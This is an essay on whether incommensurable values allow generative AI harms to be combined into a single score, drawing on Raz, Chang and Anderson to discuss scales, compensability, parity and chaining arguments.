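# Incommensurable Values and Single Harm Scores for Generative AI

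## What a single harm score claims, and the terms for comparing values

A generative AI model produces text, images or other content in response to a request. The same model may tutor students, answer questions about symptoms and screen résumés, and it can cause harm in each of these uses. A student who lets the model do her exercises learns less than she would have without it. A patient reads a reassuring answer and puts off seeing a doctor. An employer relies on the model's screening and rejects a qualified applicant.

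People who evaluate models can report such harms in two ways. They can keep a harm profile, which lists one model's harms separately by kind and context, or they can combine the entries into one score, so that a school board or a hospital can quickly see which model does less harm. Combining several measures or rankings into one is called aggregation. Whether the resulting score means anything depends on an old problem in value theory, the part of philosophy that studies what is good and bad. The problem involves two questions that have to be answered separately, which are whether people can rank things that are bad in very different ways and whether they can add them up.

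### What an evaluator assumes by publishing one number

An evaluator who gives each model a single number assumes that any two models can be ordered, because of any two numbers, either one is lower or they are equal. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) study how AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) combine several criteria, and they require an overall ranking to be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two models, one ranks at least as high as the other. It is transitive if, whenever model A ranks at least as high as model B and B ranks at least as high as model C, A also ranks at least as high as C. A list of scores automatically has both properties, even if two of the models on it have no real order.

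The evaluator also assumes that a difference of one point means the same thing wherever it comes from. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that scoring a legal test and a mathematical test from zero to one does not show that a gain of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement on each. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building indices of national performance, describes a common way to put results on such a range, which is to subtract the lowest observed value from each result and divide by the difference between the highest and the lowest. Suppose the worst tutor in a test slowed the progress of 500 students and the worst health adviser delayed care for five patients. After rescaling, both score exactly one. The procedure removes the units without measuring how bad either result is.

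Finally, the evaluator assumes compensability: less harm of one kind can make up for more harm of another. In a weighted sum of the form

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃,

where each h is an amount of harm and each w its weight, the weights are rates of exchange. If w₂ is ten times w₁, one extra unit of the second harm cancels ten fewer units of the first. Many people read weights as statements of importance, and the OECD warns that in a sum of this kind they are really trade-offs. It adds that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'". Someone who simply counts incidents has decided that one rejected applicant matters as much as one patient who delays care.

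Other formulas allow such exchanges too. *SHARP* (2026), a framework for measuring the social harms of language models, begins with a profile of four harm intensities for each response, each between zero and one. It then compounds them:

H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄).

A response with an intensity of 0.1 on two kinds of harm and zero on the others receives a score of 0.19, and so does a response with 0.19 on one kind and zero on the others. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which response it describes.

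Some evaluators do not let certain values offset others. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tests the advice that 15 models give to people whose options are limited by war, displacement or the law. It leaves harm out of its overall score so that fluency cannot make up for unsafe advice. It does report an average of physical harm (advice that could lead to injury, arrest or death) and social harm (advice that could bring punishment from family, employer or community). On a scale from one to five, where higher is safer, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 3.48 on physical harm and 2.68 on social harm, while Kimi-K2.6 scored 3.05 and 3.07. Their averages are almost the same, 3.08 and 3.06, so only the separate scores show that GPT-6.1-Sol's advice was safer physically but less safe socially than Kimi-K2.6's.

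Someone can accept a common scale and still reject compensation, so Reynolds treats them as separate questions. For example, a law firm might agree on how to measure every error its software makes and still hold that no amount of good work elsewhere makes up for a citation that nobody can trace.

### Ordinal and cardinal scales

The type of scale determines whether one point can mean the same thing everywhere. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came first and second, but not by how much. A cardinal scale, such as the runners' times in seconds, also gives meaningful differences.

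The philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, further divides cardinal scales into interval and ratio scales. An interval scale has meaningful differences but no meaningful zero. For example, water boils 180 degrees Fahrenheit above its freezing point, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. A ratio scale also has a meaningful zero, so a two-foot stick is both one foot longer than a one-foot stick and twice as long.

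Harm data often come as ordinal labels, and averaging them can produce rankings that depend on which numbers the evaluator assigns to the labels. Suppose an evaluator grades incidents as minor, moderate, serious or critical and numbers the grades 1, 2, 3 and 4. One model has caused a minor and a critical incident, for an average of 2.5. Another has caused two serious incidents, for an average of 3, and looks worse. But the numbers only represent the order of the grades, and 1, 2, 3 and 10 would represent the same order. With those numbers, the same incidents average 5.5 and 3, and the first model looks worse.

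*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) sets out the relevant principle, which comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to represent length, so a statistic about length should not depend on which one the analyst uses. Stevens sorted scales into types by which changes to the numbers keep a measurement legitimate. An ordinal scale allows any change that preserves the order, but some of these changes can alter how averages compare. Gordienko and colleagues make the same objection to averaging in AI benchmarks that include ordinal criteria, such as how easily people can interpret a model.

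Ordinal information is still useful. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, measures how unevenly harms are spread across ranked levels of severity when precise numbers are unavailable. In AIAAIC, a collection of reported AI incidents, it found that political and economic harms were the most concentrated. This result can help a regulator decide where to look first, but it does not supply a unit for adding political harms to medical ones.

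### Incommensurable, incomparable and noncomparable

The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square whose side is one. Aristotle later used the word for values so different that a single unit, such as money, might not measure them. Chang notes that the Pythagorean example was not a true case of incommensurability, since the real numbers contain both 1 and √2, but the idea of a missing common unit survived.

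Chang's handbook chapter, *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, gives the definitions that matter most for harm scores. Two things are incommensurable if no cardinal unit can represent the value of both. They are incomparable if no positive value relation holds between them with respect to a stated consideration. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things stand to each other, while "not better than" only rules something out. The trichotomy thesis is the claim that the three standard relations, better than, worse than and equally good, are the only ways two things can compare. Chang rejects this thesis and argues for a fourth relation, parity, so on Chang's view two things may be comparable even when none of the standard three holds.

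Other writers use the words differently. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), uses "incommensurable" for what Chang calls incomparable. Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2025), apply it to any two things when neither is better and they are not equally good, even if some other relation holds between them. Writers on AI can easily merge the lack of a common metric with the lack of any comparison. The legal scholar Allan McCay, for example, introducing a 2025 article on AI and incommensurability, describes incommensurable considerations as ones that "cannot be meaningfully compared by a single metric". From here on, "incommensurable" means only that there is no common cardinal unit.

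If two things are commensurable, they are also comparable. When one unit measures the value of both, each has some number of those units, and comparing the numbers shows whether the first has more value than the second, less, or the same. So incomparable things are always incommensurable.

The reverse does not hold, because options can be ranked without a unit that measures them. In Chang's example, a person can spend a bonus on a new car or donate it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures the value of both options, and the donation may still be morally better. The same is true of harms. A delay that lets a treatable cancer become fatal causes a greater loss of well-being than a week of wasted algebra practice, although nobody can say how many times greater. In between are comparisons that the philosopher Derek Parfit thought could be measured only imprecisely, which Chang describes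 as having a rough range of values instead of an exact figure.

If lost learning and delayed care have no common unit, a critic of harm scores can conclude that adding them is a mistake, but not that ranking them is. A defender who shows that one harm is plainly worse has not yet shown that the two can be added.

A comparison can also fail because the consideration does not apply. The number four has no taste, so it cannot be compared with a dream for tastiness. Chang calls such pairs noncomparable. Similarly, an image generator that cannot read résumés has no record of fair or unfair screening. The right entry in its profile is a blank, because entering a zero would give it a perfect result on a test that does not apply.

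### Every comparison needs a respect

One stick can be greater than another only in some respect, such as length or mass. Chang argues that the same is true of value comparisons: one thing is better or worse than another only in some respect, called the covering consideration. Two careers might be incomparable with respect to well-being but easy to compare with respect to economic security.

So the question of whether a delay in care is worse than a wrongful rejection is incomplete without a covering consideration. The delay will usually be worse with respect to loss of health, but the rejection may be worse with respect to injustice, particularly if the employer rejected the applicant because of her sex or race. Two evaluators may agree on the facts and still rank these harms differently because they have different covering considerations in mind.

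According to Chang, some philosophers, including Raz and James Griffin, think the consideration need not be substantive. They allow a bare heading such as "value" or "prudential value" to serve as the consideration, as though all values were already ranked. Some rankings do seem to need no further explanation. Human life, for example, is surely more important than a good meal. Chang replies with the case of an emergency-room doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but stops after 16 and sometimes has a fine dinner. The doctor has not misjudged the value of life, because her choice depends on a balance among several values, and that balance sometimes favours the meal.

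If Chang is right, the makers of an "overall harm" score have to state what overall harm consists of, for instance loss of well-being, or loss of well-being together with injustice. Otherwise no one can check whether the ranking is correct.

### Values, particular harms and whole models

People who ask whether harms are comparable may have different kinds of things in mind. Some ask about abstract values, such as learning, health and fair treatment. Others ask about particular harms, such as one student's lost term and one patient's three-week delay. A buyer or regulator usually wants to compare whole models, each of which causes many harms of several kinds.

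Even if two values can't be compared in the abstract, particular instances of them may be comparable. Chang supposes that happiness and the pleasure of eating might be incomparable with respect to well-being. Even then, the happiness of achieving a worthwhile lifelong goal could be comparable with the pleasure of a lukewarm cup of coffee. Very strong instances of one value are often comparable with very weak instances of another. Similarly, someone may doubt that health ranks above education in general but still be certain that a fatal delay in treatment is worse than a dull lesson.

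Comparing whole models raises a further difficulty, because each combines many harms. The four invented profiles below give the number of harms per 100,000 uses in each context, so the first column is per 100,000 tutoring sessions and the second is per 100,000 health questions.

| Model | Education: students who learn less | Health: patients who delay care | Employment: qualified applicants wrongly rejected |
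|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 100 | 3 | 25 |
| C | 320 | 4 | 30 |
| D | 100 | 30 | 25 |

The figures within a column form a ratio scale. Model B sets back a third as many students as model A, and model D matches B except in health, where its rate is ten times as high. Figures in different columns share no such scale, because a count of patients and a count of students are not yet amounts of any common value. Even a single column combines harms of different sizes, since a delay of two days and a delay of two months each add one to the count.

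Two models can be comparable even if the kinds of harm they cause are not. Suppose that lost learning, delayed care and wrongful rejection are incomparable in every respect that matters. Model A still does less harm than model C because its rate is lower in all three contexts. One model dominates another if it does no worse on any kind of harm and better on at least one, so model A dominates model C.

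Conversely, ranking the harms may not be enough to rank models A and B. Suppose everyone agrees that a delay in care is worse than a wrongful rejection, and that a wrongful rejection is worse than a loss of learning. At equal use in each context, a buyer who switches from A to B spares 200 students a loss of learning, but one more patient delays care and five more applicants lose a fair chance at a job. To know whether that is an improvement, the buyer needs to know how much worse one harm is than another, or needs some other reason for choosing.

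## Raz: some goods and harms cannot be ranked

The choice between models A and B was hard even with an agreed ranking of the harms. The legal and political philosopher Joseph Raz thought that some things have no ranking relative to each other. He argued for this in chapter 13 of *The Morality of Freedom* and returned to it in the essay "Incommensurability and Agency" (1997). Raz wrote about careers, friendships and marriages, but if his arguments also hold for harms, an evaluator who ranks every student's lost learning against every applicant's rejection will sometimes report an order that does not exist.

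### Two careers and the failure of transitivity

According to Raz, two things are incomparable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally valuable. His best-known example is a person who could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but it does not follow that they are equally good or that the person could just as well toss a coin.

Raz has a test for that conclusion. Suppose a small raise makes the legal career slightly better. If the two careers had been equally good before the raise, the legal career would now be better than the musical one. Yet a small raise does not seem to settle the choice between law and music. So the two careers were not equally good.

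Raz calls the mark of such cases a "failure of transitivity". The relation that fails to be transitive is "neither better nor worse than", while "better than" remains transitive. The improved legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical career, which is neither better nor worse than the original legal career, but the improved legal career is better than the original. Exact equality is always transitive. If one stick is as long as a second, and the second is as long as a third, then the first is as long as the third.

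Raz regards this pattern as sufficient for incomparability but not necessary. He also distinguishes incomparability from a near tie, since incomparable options need not be close in value and a choice between them can shape a whole life. He does not think such choices are rare. *Beyond Rationalism*, an essay on how reasons explain action, quotes the view he rejects, that people typically do what they think the strongest reason supports. According to Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incomparability, Raz holds that reasons determine which options are eligible and the will picks one of them.

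### The small improvement argument applied to two harms

Chang named this the small improvement argument. A version about preferences is older than Raz's book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to R. Duncan Luce, who published it in 1958 and credited Howard Raiffa.

With harms, an improvement is a small reduction. Suppose a student lets a chatbot do her exercises and ends the year 12 weeks behind in algebra. Meanwhile, a screening model wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, who spends three months in a worse job before finding a suitable one. If the covering consideration is loss of well-being, the argument runs as follows:

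1. Neither harm is worse than the other.
2. Falling 11 weeks behind is less bad than falling 12 weeks behind.
3. Falling 11 weeks behind is not less bad than the rejection.
4. Therefore the two original harms are not equally bad, and none of the three standard relations holds between them.

The conclusion also relies on the principle that if two things are equally bad, anything less bad than one is less bad than the other.

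If the premises are true, no numerical score can represent these harms correctly. Let s₁₂ and s₁₁ be the scores for the two setbacks and r the score for the rejection, with higher scores for worse harms. Because neither of the original harms is worse, the evaluator has to set s₁₂ = r. Because the shorter setback is less bad, s₁₁ < s₁₂. Then s₁₁ < r, which means the shorter setback is less bad than the rejection and contradicts the third premise. Adjusting the weights cannot remove the contradiction, because it arises with any numbers.

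A critic would do best to attack the claim that neither harm is worse. The only evidence for that claim is that someone has thought about both and found no answer, which would also happen if one harm were slightly worse and the evaluator did not know enough to see it. She may not know whether the student hopes to take a course that requires algebra, or whether the applicant had savings. The claim that the shorter setback is not less bad than the rejection has the same weakness. It is hard to deny, though, that 11 weeks is a smaller setback than 12 for the same student in the same subject. Other critics appeal to the vagueness of "worse", and some hold that the logic of comparative words guarantees that any two things can be ranked.

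Raz's defenders can answer that more information does not always help. Someone may know both careers thoroughly and still be unable to rank them, even after a small rise in one salary. This answer is more convincing for careers than for harm data, because an incident report may contain little more than the fact that a model rejected a qualified applicant. An evaluator's failure to rank two such reports is better evidence that the reports lack detail than that the harms cannot be ranked.

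The argument also applies only to particular pairs. If the student had missed only one lesson, her loss would clearly be smaller than the applicant's, so the argument cannot show that harms in education and employment are incomparable in general. Even for the pair in the example, incomparability follows only if the trichotomy thesis is true, which Chang denies.

### Refusing money to leave a spouse

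In Raz's other argument, someone offers a married person a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would easily refuse, and would be indignant at the suggestion that they might accept. Raz thinks this response is part of what it is to have such a relationship. On his view, certain relationships partly consist in regarding them as incomparable with money. The philosophical literature calls this view constitutive incommensurability, although the claim is about incomparability.

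Many of the same people would take a better-paid job that kept them away from home for a month. Raz explains the difference by what each act symbolises. Work and companionship are both parts of a life, and people may legitimately balance them in their own way. Taking cash for not seeing one's spouse treats the spouse's company as something for sale. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, gives a similar pair of cases. Most people would refuse a lump sum for exposure to a carcinogen, but many accept a higher wage for a job with the same exposure.

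Chang reconstructs the rest of Raz's argument as a process of elimination, using friendship as the example. A person who refuses to sell a friendship shows high regard for it, and that regard must rest on some belief about how friendship and money compare. It cannot be the belief that friendship is worse than money or equally good. It cannot be the belief that friendship is better either, because someone who held it should be willing to pay for a new friend, and people are not. The remaining possibility is that they believe the two are incomparable.

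Raz has another reason for denying that friendship is worth more than money. If it were, he thinks, people who gave up friendship for money would be acting "wrongly and against reason", and most of us do not judge them that way. According to Raz, someone who says money matters more to them than friends is incapable of having friends, but has not made a mistake.

Chang finds it hard to believe that friendship requires any such view. Surely someone can judge that a friendship is worth more than a dollar, or a box of Cracker Jack, and still be a good friend. Chang also imagines people who have never considered whether friendship and money are comparable. If asked, their answer may depend on which philosophical argument persuades them, and it would be strange if that answer determined whether they had ever had friends. Whether they would sell a friendship for a dollar would be much better evidence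 of whether they had friends.

The refusals also have a simpler explanation. A person might rank avoiding a direct sale first, having the friendship second and having the money third. Anyone with this ranking would refuse both to sell a friend and to buy one, although all three items are comparable. Raz admitted that this ranking fits the behaviour, but replied that it does not describe how people value these things. Since the refusals fit both accounts, they are not enough to show that Raz's is correct.

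Chang also objects that Raz makes incomparability relative to social convention. Conventions determine what friendship requires, and people outside the practice need not share its beliefs. Friendship and money may then be incomparable for one person and comparable for another, with no neutral standpoint from which either is wrong. The best reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests, is that this may be all the incomparability Raz needs. If reason permits a life devoted to companionship or one devoted to money, there is no general way to settle conflicts between the two, and the answer depends on which life a person has chosen.

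Chang doubts that reason is always so permissive. Someone who has life's necessities but no close relationships, and who could gain friends as easily as luxuries, would make a mistake by choosing the luxuries. The reply also works better in private life than in public decisions. A spouse can refuse an offer by appealing to what marriage means to the couple, but a regulator has to justify to people who follow different conventions how it treats harms.

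### Anderson on comparisons that serve no purpose

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson defends a version that does not depend on who takes part in a practice. She is a pragmatist about value and holds that calling something good means roughly that it is rational to adopt a favourable attitude towards it. Likewise, a judgement that one thing is better than another must be able to guide some attitude or action. If comparing the overall values of two goods serves no practical function, she holds that the comparison has no truth value and the goods are incomparable.

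The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Anderson's conclusion differs from Raz's. Raz thinks it is false that friendship is better than money, while Anderson thinks this claim is neither true nor false. Chang's 1997 introduction counts both as incomparability.

Anderson describes three situations in which there may be no good reason to compare goods. Sometimes comparing is pointless, as with ranking every work of art ever made. Sometimes it is sensible to choose by whim or mood, as when deciding how to spend a free Sunday afternoon. And sometimes two goods play such different roles in a person's thinking that comparing them directly makes no sense. Suppose a woman can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks she should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, rather than how much each is worth.

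Chang replies that people sometimes need comparisons that seem pointless in the abstract. The judge of a youth art contest who receives a bad poem and subway graffiti as entries has to compare their aesthetic merits, though there is usually no reason to do so. By Anderson's own principle, that comparison then has a use and can be true or false. Similarly, a safety team that can repair only one fault this month needs to know whether to start with the tutor or the résumé screener, even if ranking all the harms that AI models have caused would be pointless.

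Anderson could best reply that a limited use justifies only a limited comparison. The judge needs to know which entry has more merit for this contest, not which has more value overall. The safety team may need to know which fault will set back more people before the next update, and that question can have an answer even if the question of which fault does more harm overall has none. With this reply, Anderson would keep part of her view but concede that very different things can be compared when someone has a reason to compare them. She would also come close to accepting Chang's requirement that every comparison have a covering consideration.

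Chang observes that being allowed to choose on a whim does not remove the reasons for choosing one option over another. A diner may pick chocolate cake over passion fruit mousse on a whim and could still have good reason to compare their nutritional content.

Anderson and Chang disagree more deeply over the case of the mother and the friend. Anderson distinguishes goods with weight, which people can add up and maximise, from goods with status, each of which people should give its due. She holds that ranking friends and mothers would treat them as goods with weight. Chang answers that this confuses comparing with measuring, since people can rank two friendships without a unit of friendship. In *Incomparability and Practical Reason* (1997), Chang also says that the daughter clearly ought to save her mother precisely because her mother's life is more valuable.

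Chang's distinction blocks Anderson's argument from status to incomparability, but it does not answer her objection to adding. A hospital owes its patients careful advice, and an employer owes applicants fair consideration. An evaluator who adds up failures in these duties treats them as amounts of one thing, and Anderson objects to giving such goods a weight for this reason. Someone who says only that a fatal failure of care was worse than an unfair rejection does not treat them this way.

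### Whether pricing discrimination is a wrong of its own

Discrimination may seem the harm that most resembles Raz's example. Suppose an employer learns that its screening model rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, and the vendor offers a discount if the employer keeps using it. An employer who takes the discount is selling the applicants' fair treatment. A woman who later found out could complain about the sale as well as the lost job, much as a spouse could complain that their partner had taken money to stay away.

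Raz's contrast between direct and indirect exchange also applies to this case. An employer with a limited budget may spend part of it on testing for bias and part on preventing workplace accidents. If the split is reasonable, no applicant can complain that the employer has put a price on her equal treatment, even though spending more on testing would have prevented some wrongful rejections.

Raz thinks that a person who prefers money to friends commits no wrong and simply misses out on friendship. An employer, however, cannot excuse discrimination by saying that it has chosen not to take part in the practice of equal treatment, because the prohibition applies whether or not it takes part. Raz's argument can explain why refusing to set a price is part of treating people as equals, but if the incomparability held only for those who accept the practice, it would not explain why everyone must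 refuse.

Awarding damages need not mean putting a price on a wrong, as the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin shows in *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993). In her example, a person loses an arm in an accident and receives $100,000. On one understanding, the payment is like a purchase, and the right sum makes the victim indifferent between keeping the arm and losing it with compensation. On another, the payment is redress. It requires the wrongdoer to recognise the wrong and shows the victim that others take her rights seriously, without implying that an arm is worth $100,000.

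Radin is writing about personal injury, but the same distinction applies to discrimination. A tribunal can order an employer to pay a rejected applicant without suggesting that other employers may discriminate if they pay the same amount. It can also rank two acts of discrimination by awarding more for the worse one, even if no sum of money is equivalent to either.

### What should not be traded may still be comparable

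Two things can be comparable even if it is wrong to trade one for the other. Chang's thesis illustrates this with two offers. In one, an eccentric billionaire will pay Chang a million dollars to end a close friendship. In the other, Chang can earn a million dollars by chopping weeds in the Australian outback, knowing that the move will end the friendship. Most people think there is nothing wrong with weighing up the job offer. Chang then supposes that the job has no other benefits, such as enjoyment or useful experience, and finds no remaining difference that would make it wrong to weigh up the billionaire's offer. Chang concludes that there is no rule against comparing the friendship with the money, although there may well be a rule against giving up the friendship for the money in either case.

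Even if there were a rule against comparing the friendship with the money, it would not make the two incomparable. People can have a duty not to consider a choice because they promised not to, or because they have no time, and neither reason affects how the options compare. Similarly, a friend may owe it to Eve to dismiss the offer at once, but that duty doesn't settle whether the friendship is better than the money.

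The wrongness of a trade can be evidence that a ranking exists. Incomparability is symmetric, so if friendship and money are incomparable, neither ranks higher. But selling a friendship insults only the friendship, and a rule that protects only the friendship fits better with the view that the friendship is worth more. Similarly, when people call a great pianist "incomparable", they mean that the pianist is far better than the others.

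Chang's 2001 paper calls this relation emphatic comparability. One thing is emphatically better than another if it is better and would remain better however much the other improved in its own kind. A close friendship is emphatically better than a million dollars if it is better than that sum and any larger one. Many people similarly think that rejecting applicants because of their sex is worse than spending $1,000, or any larger sum, on a fairer procedure.

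A weighted sum cannot express such a judgement if costs have no upper limit, because a large enough cost will outweigh the discrimination whatever positive weights the evaluator chooses. People who refuse that exchange must therefore reject compensability between cost and discrimination, but they can still say which is worse.

The judgement need not cover everything under the same heading. Chang describes a distant, slightly awkward friendship with the local butcher that is worth having but not better than a million dollars' worth of goods. Similarly, an online form discriminates if it asks women one trivial question that it doesn't ask men, but this may be a lesser harm than a payroll error that costs thousands of workers a month's wages.

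## Chang: unlike things can be compared by a fourth relation, parity

Ruth Chang argues that two things can be comparable even when neither ranks above the other and they are not equal. She bases this on comparisons between things of different kinds, which she thinks people often make easily, as when someone judges the payroll error worse than the discriminatory question. Where Raz concludes that two careers are incomparable, Chang thinks a fourth relation, parity, may hold between them.

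### Mozart and a very bad sculptor

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, compares the creativity of Mozart, Michelangelo and Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, even though one is a composer and the other a sculptor. The difference between music and sculpture is therefore not enough to make Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable. Chang calls an outstanding instance of a value notable and a very poor one nominal. In her view, a notable instance of one value is almost always comparable with a nominal instance of another.

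The same is true of harms. Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he has indigestion, and he stays at home and dies. Suppose also that a tutoring model tells a student that seven times eight is 54, and her teacher corrects the mistake. The death is a far greater loss of well-being, so the two harms can be compared even though one belongs to health and the other to education. Belonging to different domains therefore doesn't by itself make harms incomparable.

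It does not follow that harms in health are generally worse than harms in education. A chatbot that leads someone to treat a mild rash a day late does less harm than a tutor that leaves a child unable to read. Chang explains comparisons between abstract values through comparisons between their instances, and imagines God making them for a woman called Mary. A good romantic relationship would add more to Mary's well-being than her favourite dessert, but the best meal of her life would add more than a birthday greeting from a distant acquaintance. God would have to compare every pair of instances in every possible circumstance before saying how happiness compares with the pleasure of eating. Chang admits that we know little about how these comparisons would combine into a general one. An evaluator who ranks all medical harms above all educational ones has not made these comparisons.

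### The chaining argument

Mozart and Michelangelo are much harder to compare. Suppose neither was more creative than the other and, by the small improvement argument, they were not equally creative either. Many philosophers would then call them incomparable by definition.

Chang answers by imagining someone who thinks that "better than" and "worse than" are the only ways to compare things. Given two identical bowls of ice cream, this person declares them incomparable because neither tastes better. Most of us would reply that he has overlooked a relation, "equally good". People who recognise only these three relations may have overlooked a fourth, and they cannot rule this out by choosing a definition of "incomparable" that supports their view.

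To show that there is a fourth relation, Chang connects the hard comparison to the easy one. Imagine a sculptor exactly like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect of creativity, then another who is slightly worse again, and so on down to Talentlessi. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the argument from the bottom of this series upwards. Slightly simplified, it runs:

1. Mozart is neither more nor less creative than Michelangelo, and they are not equally creative.
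2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is more creative.
3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in a single respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
5. Therefore Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.
6. Since none of the three standard relations holds between them, a fourth one does.

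The fourth step relies on what Chang calls the Small Unidimensional Difference Principle. Under this principle, if two very different things are comparable, a small change to one of them in a single respect cannot make them incomparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that a career in hang gliding and one in corporate law could stop being comparable because one of them changed slightly. She adds that comparable things always have a difference in value, which is zero if they are equal, while incomparable things have no such difference, not even zero. A tiny change hardly seems enough to leave two comparable things without one.

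Chang claims only that each small change preserves comparability. She does not infer that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo from the fact that both are comparable with Talentlessi. That argument would be quicker, but it requires comparability to be transitive, which philosophers dispute.

Chang accepts that even this claim has exceptions. Some economists have held that nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, but they could still say that a situation is better if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Suppose two people have well-being of 10 and 9 in one situation, and of 9 and 10 in another. By this rule the situations are incomparable. If the first person's well-being in the second situation rises from 9 to 10, that situation becomes better, so a small change has made incomparable things comparable. Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where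 people can balance the relevant respects against each other.

A series of small changes can also introduce a new value. In Chang's example, a lawyer's salary rises in small steps from $82,000, the median US income at the time, to $515,600, the average income of the richest one percent of households at the time. At some point the lawyer joins the upper class, which may affect how good the career is in a way that salary alone does not. The steps would then differ in more than salary. To address this, Chang suggests adding a weaker form of the new value to the earlier careers, or working from both ends, improving one career while making the other worse.

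### From one lost day to twelve lost weeks

A similar chain connects the student who fell 12 weeks behind in algebra with the wrongly rejected applicant. Suppose again that neither harm is worse in terms of lost well-being, and that they are not equally bad in those terms.

If the student had fallen only one school day behind, her loss would clearly have been smaller than the applicant's, so the two harms would be comparable. By Chang's principle, adding a single day to her loss cannot make comparable harms incomparable. At five school days a week, 59 such additions bring her loss to the full 12 weeks, so the harms are still comparable at that point. Since none of the standard relations holds between them, they are on a par.

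Both of Chang's exceptions could break this chain. For example, after 40 days the student may fail an examination and lose her place in next year's course. That is a new harm, and it is more than another day of lost learning. Someone building the chain could follow Chang's suggestion and give the student a small chance of losing her place from the start.

The other exception is more serious, because the student and the applicant are different people. If nobody could compare one person's losses with another's, the principle would not apply to this pair. But then nobody could say that the death of the man with chest pain was a greater loss than the student's multiplication mistake. Anyone who thinks it was greater has to accept that losses to different people are sometimes comparable, though not that they always are.

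### Equality, rough equality, ignorance and incomparability

A small improvement breaks a tie but need not disturb parity, so the student's setback may still be on a par with the rejection after it shrinks from 12 weeks to 11. James Griffin and Derek Parfit described cases of this kind as rough equality. Chang reads Parfit as keeping only three ways to compare things, each with a precise and a rough form. Chang thinks parity is a separate relation rather than a rough form of equality. In ordinary speech, "roughly equal" also suggests that it hardly matters which option a person takes, and *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice* (Boot, 2008) uses the phrase this way. It would be strange to say that about a choice between law and music. But Parfit need not have meant this, since he too appealed to small improvements that fail to settle a comparison. He and Chang disagree more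 about how to explain such cases than about whether they exist.

Chang also denies that in these cases we simply do not know which option is better. In *Hard Choices*, she describes a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. The patient is the authority on which would hurt more, and may judge that neither would hurt more and that they would not hurt equally. Chang thinks people who lack this authority can still be certain enough to act. Someone on the way to work can be sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights, though she would need to be much surer that she had not left her baby in a hot car.

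Parity, unlike incomparability, is a positive relation. Chang therefore argues in *Human in the Loop!* that although nothing about how incomparable options relate makes it wrong to flip a coin between them, a coin flip is never a proper way to choose between options that are on a par, unless there is an outside reason for it, such as saving time.

The philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz explain these cases without a chain. According to Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, they start from the preferences that a reasonable person may have. If it is permissible to prefer either option, neither is better and the two are not equally good. They compare the permissible rankings to members of a jury, who may disagree even when the whole jury is in one person's mind.

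Suppose one reasonable person thinks the applicant's rejection is as bad as falling nine weeks behind in algebra, and another thinks it is as bad as falling 15 weeks behind. The first will consider a 12-week setback worse than the rejection, and the second will consider it less bad. They will still disagree if the setback is reduced to 11 weeks, but at eight weeks both will consider it the smaller harm. As in the cases that interest Raz and Chang, a small improvement doesn't settle the comparison but a larger one does.

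This account makes parity less mysterious, but it does not show that Chang is right to call such things comparable. Raz could agree that reason permits either preference and say that this is what he means by incomparability. Chang is less permissive. She thinks that after we list the acceptable ways to weigh the relevant respects, there is a further question about which to adopt.

### Objections to the chain

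The chaining argument resembles the sorites paradox. Someone with £1 is not rich, and gaining one more pound cannot make a person rich. Repeating this step 999,999 times implies that someone with a million pounds is not rich. The argument fails because "rich" is vague, and Elson suspects that Chang's argument fails because "comparable" is vague too.

Chang foresaw this worry. Not every argument of this form is a sorites, since mathematicians use the same form to prove results about all the natural numbers. Chang also points out that people can be more or less bald, whereas two things seem to be either comparable or not. She is not sure that this settles the matter, and it probably doesn't, since "heap" is the standard example of a vague word even though we don't ordinarily say that one pile of sand is more of a heap than another.

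Her main reply concerns Herbert, a borderline case of baldness. If Jack had to classify Herbert as bald or not bald, and nothing depended on the answer, he could reasonably flip a coin. If Jill classified Herbert differently, they would have nothing to argue about. But if Jack said that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill denied it, they would really disagree and could give reasons. Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are not a borderline case of "more creative than".

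Elson is willing to grant this but thinks it does not address another kind of vagueness. Michelangelo may be definitely incomparable with Mozart even if there is no exact point in the series at which the sculptors become incomparable with Mozart, just as a millionaire is definitely rich although no particular pound made her so. If the student's setback becomes incomparable with the rejection somewhere between one day and 60, with no sharp boundary, no single extra day will seem to make them incomparable, and Chang's principle would then seem true even if it were false.

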